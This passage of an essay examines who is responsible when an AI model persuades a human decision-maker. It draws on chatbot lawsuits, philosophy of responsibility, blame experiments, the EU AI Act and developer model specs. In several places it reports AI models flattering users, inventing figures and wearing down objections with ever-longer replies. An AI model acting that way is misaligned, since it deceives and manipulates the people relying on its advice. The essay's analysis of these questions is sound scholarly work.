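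The plaintiffs have mostly treated the chatbot as a faulty product, so they haven't had to show that it overpowered anyone. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* describes a suit against Google over its Gemini chatbot and a 13-year-old girl, who survived. The suit alleges defective design and failure to warn, among other things. Google replied that its search AI features connect people in crisis with support. Claims like these depend on what the company built and what it knew, so the plaintiffs don't have to claim that the software wanted anything.

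In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a suit based on that approach to go ahead. A mother had sued Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, after her son's death. The judge declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the product had caused the death.

### No author, or too many

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. People are normally responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If the machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its maker and operator may both be unable to predict its behaviour, and Matthias thought it would then be unfair to hold either responsible. Society could stop using such machines, an option he considered unrealistic, or accept that traditional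 ideas of responsibility would not cover some of the harm they do.

The obvious reply is that releasing something unpredictable is itself a choice. A man who keeps a tiger can't predict when it will bite, which is why we hold him responsible when it does. Matthias's argument is stronger for harms that nobody had reason to expect. But developers now have reason to expect that a model may flatter its users, invent figures or defend a bad answer, even though they can't predict in which conversation.

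The analyst's case also differs from that of a machine acting alone, because a person made the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish has described how human operators often take the blame for systems they barely controlled. She calls such an operator a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected in a storm, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. Much of the public discussion then centred on the pilots' errors.

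Matthias worries that nobody can fairly be held responsible, while Elish worries that somebody will be blamed anyway. Both could apply to the worn-down analyst. Her name is on the memo, so her manager will ask her about it first, and he may never ask why the firm gave her one evening to argue with a system that could keep answering all night. Stackpole reports a warning that persuasion bombing can "blur accountability", but a signature may make responsibility look clearer than it is.

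In the preprint *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026) claims that a person can be in control of a decision that still has no author. In his example, a recruiter reviews an AI system's ranking of job applicants and can overrule it. The system predicts who will be a "high performer", a standard drawn from old records that she has never examined. The firm can name her as the person who decided, but she did not judge what merit should mean. For this reason, Walton thinks that simply blaming her would be closer to scapegoating than to accountability.

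Walton adds that better systems make the problem worse, because a good record makes it reasonable to stop checking, and the person then isn't looking when the system fails. He runs a company that builds AI systems for small businesses. He discloses that several models helped him draft the paper and accepts that he must answer for its final form, which is the same arrangement he recommends for everyone else.

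His claim is right about the recruiter but too strong about the decision. Somebody chose the records, somebody decided what the system should predict, and a manager decided to buy it. The ranking therefore has several partial authors, most of whom the recruiter never met. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that each can plausibly blame the others. If nobody examined the standard, whoever should have done so also failed, and people can be responsible for a decision even if it has no author.

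### Separate duties

One way to assign responsibility among several parties is to ask what each was supposed to do, rather than what share of the result each owns. The analyst should recommend what she believes after reasonable checks, and tell her manager if she has doubts. The firm decides how much time she has, whether anybody else reads her memo, and whether to praise staff for speed. Only the developer can change how the model responds to an objection, and it should test for known faults and warn customers about those it can't remove.

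The developer, the firm and the analyst can each fail in their duties without the others failing. If the developer releases a model that it knows will invent figures under pressure, it has failed even if analysts catch every one. The firm is at fault if it sets impossible deadlines, however well the model works. These duties remain clear when nobody can determine what persuaded the analyst that evening.

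In private law, an employer can be liable for an employee's negligence without having done anything wrong itself. An adviser can also be liable for careless advice, even though the client made the decision. The House of Lords accepted this in 1963 in *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, a case about a bank that had given a reassuring report on a customer's finances. The bank was not liable because it had stated that it took no responsibility for the report. Chatbot companies also display notices that their products make mistakes, though a general notice does little to help a user identify which figure to doubt.

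A Canadian tribunal applied similar principles to a chatbot in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. A professional analyst can't use that argument so easily, because her firm pays her to check.

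### How people divide the blame

Ordinary people's judgments about causes show who is likely to be blamed for a decision, though they don't settle who deserves it. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers draws on experimental psychology to argue for two of Hart and Honoré's principles, that people tend to pick out something abnormal or somebody's choice as the cause of an event. People may therefore blame an analyst who accepts a model's recommendation, because accepting it is a choice, while the model's long replies may by now seem normal.

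Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha ran two experiments in 2021, each with 200 people, about decisions on whether to release defendants on bail. Participants blamed an AI about as much as a human with the same task. They assigned humans more responsibility of other kinds, such as a duty to get the decision right. They also expected both humans and AI systems to justify themselves, whether they had made the decision or only advised on it.

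Following an AI's advice can protect a person from blame. In another 2021 study, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor less harshly if he accepted the advice than if he rejected it. Rejecting a recommendation for unusual treatment gave him no comparable protection. If reviewers expect their managers to judge them in the same way, they have a motive to agree with the AI regardless of its arguments.

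Work on shared control gives Elish some support. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a driver and an automated car both made mistakes before a fatal crash, people blamed the driver more. The persuader's intentions matter too. Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw found in 2015 that people blamed a wrongdoer less if a third party had arranged the situation so that he would commit that specific wrong. In 2017, Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo found that manipulation reduced blame most when it bypassed the person's mental states.

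These results predict that people will judge an analyst harshly if a model persuaded her, because the model had no plan for her and influenced her through her own reasoning. But the participants all read short fictional stories, and the experiments on intention involved human manipulators. Researchers should test the analyst's case directly by varying whether the three rounds of argument come from a colleague or a model, and whether the adviser has something to gain.

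### What the AI Act and the developers require

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these duties law. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The techniques must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to impose fines since that August.

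The ban covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a company can't escape it merely by saying it intended no harm. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission recognised that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it to. The law is therefore closer to Klenk's test for manipulation than to accounts that require a manipulator with an aim. Ordinary persuasion remains lawful, however, and a page of relevant figures is hard to describe as a manipulative technique, even when the reader is tired.

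Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those used for hiring or credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and disregard or reverse their output. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

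The analyst's tool is probably not high-risk, since it compares companies and does not score people. Even if Article 14 applied, it would mostly give her abilities she already had. She could disregard the model's recommendation at any time, but in the worn-down version she lacked the energy to keep doing so. Requiring that she be able to overrule a system does not prevent the system from talking her out of it.

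The developers' own rules deal with persuasion more directly. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, said that a model must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. They listed manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis as forms of steering. They also told models not to flatter users or change factual answers to please them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to influence people only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. It treats any influence that Claude would be unwilling to disclose as a warning sign, and asks Claude to help people reason for themselves.

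Both companies allow a model to write a one-sided essay on request, so the analyst could still ask for the best case for brand B. By these standards, the compliments and invented figures in the BCG exercise were faults. The length of the replies is harder to judge, since each point could still be honest and relevant.

These documents describe what the companies want, but training doesn't always achieve it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. A user usually can't sue a company merely for falling short of its published aims. But after publishing them, the company can't easily claim that it never imagined its model might manipulate someone.

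### Responsibility for the four recommendations

The convinced analyst is fully responsible for recommending A, and she can justify the recommendation to her manager. She checked the figures, weighed the store managers' worries and made a reasonable bet that failed. She deserves little or no blame, and it would be odd to blame the developer, whose product gave her a sound argument. She would deserve credit for the same reasons if the investment had succeeded.

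The analyst who deferred to the model is harder to defend. She put her name to a judgment that she had mostly left to the model, and her manager thought it was hers. She could have told him in one line how much she had relied on the model. If the firm had urged its staff to trust the model and to write twice as many memos with it, the firm could hardly complain when they did. The developer shares responsibility mainly if it advertised a reliability that it had never tested.

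More parties share the blame in the version where the analyst is worn down. She should have written that she had an unanswered worry about A's designs, since that would have taken much less energy than winning the argument. Her tiredness makes the omission easier to forgive, but she is still partly at fault. The firm is at fault if it left an important decision to one person late at night with nobody to review it. The developer is at fault if it knew that its model answered objections with longer and longer replies and did nothing about it. On Feinberg's account, the decision belongs partly to whoever applied the pressure, but the pressure here was modest, far less than Carter put on Roy.

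The misled analyst is responsible for not checking the figure of 60 per cent. Her fault is small if she could reasonably have taken the table for a summary of the company's own records, and larger if she knew that the model sometimes invented numbers. The developer bears more responsibility here than in the other versions, because its product presented as fact a figure that had no source. If the company that built the tool had told it to favour A and to make up whatever figures would help, that company would resemble the false friend who sends the swimmer out, and would bear most of the blame.
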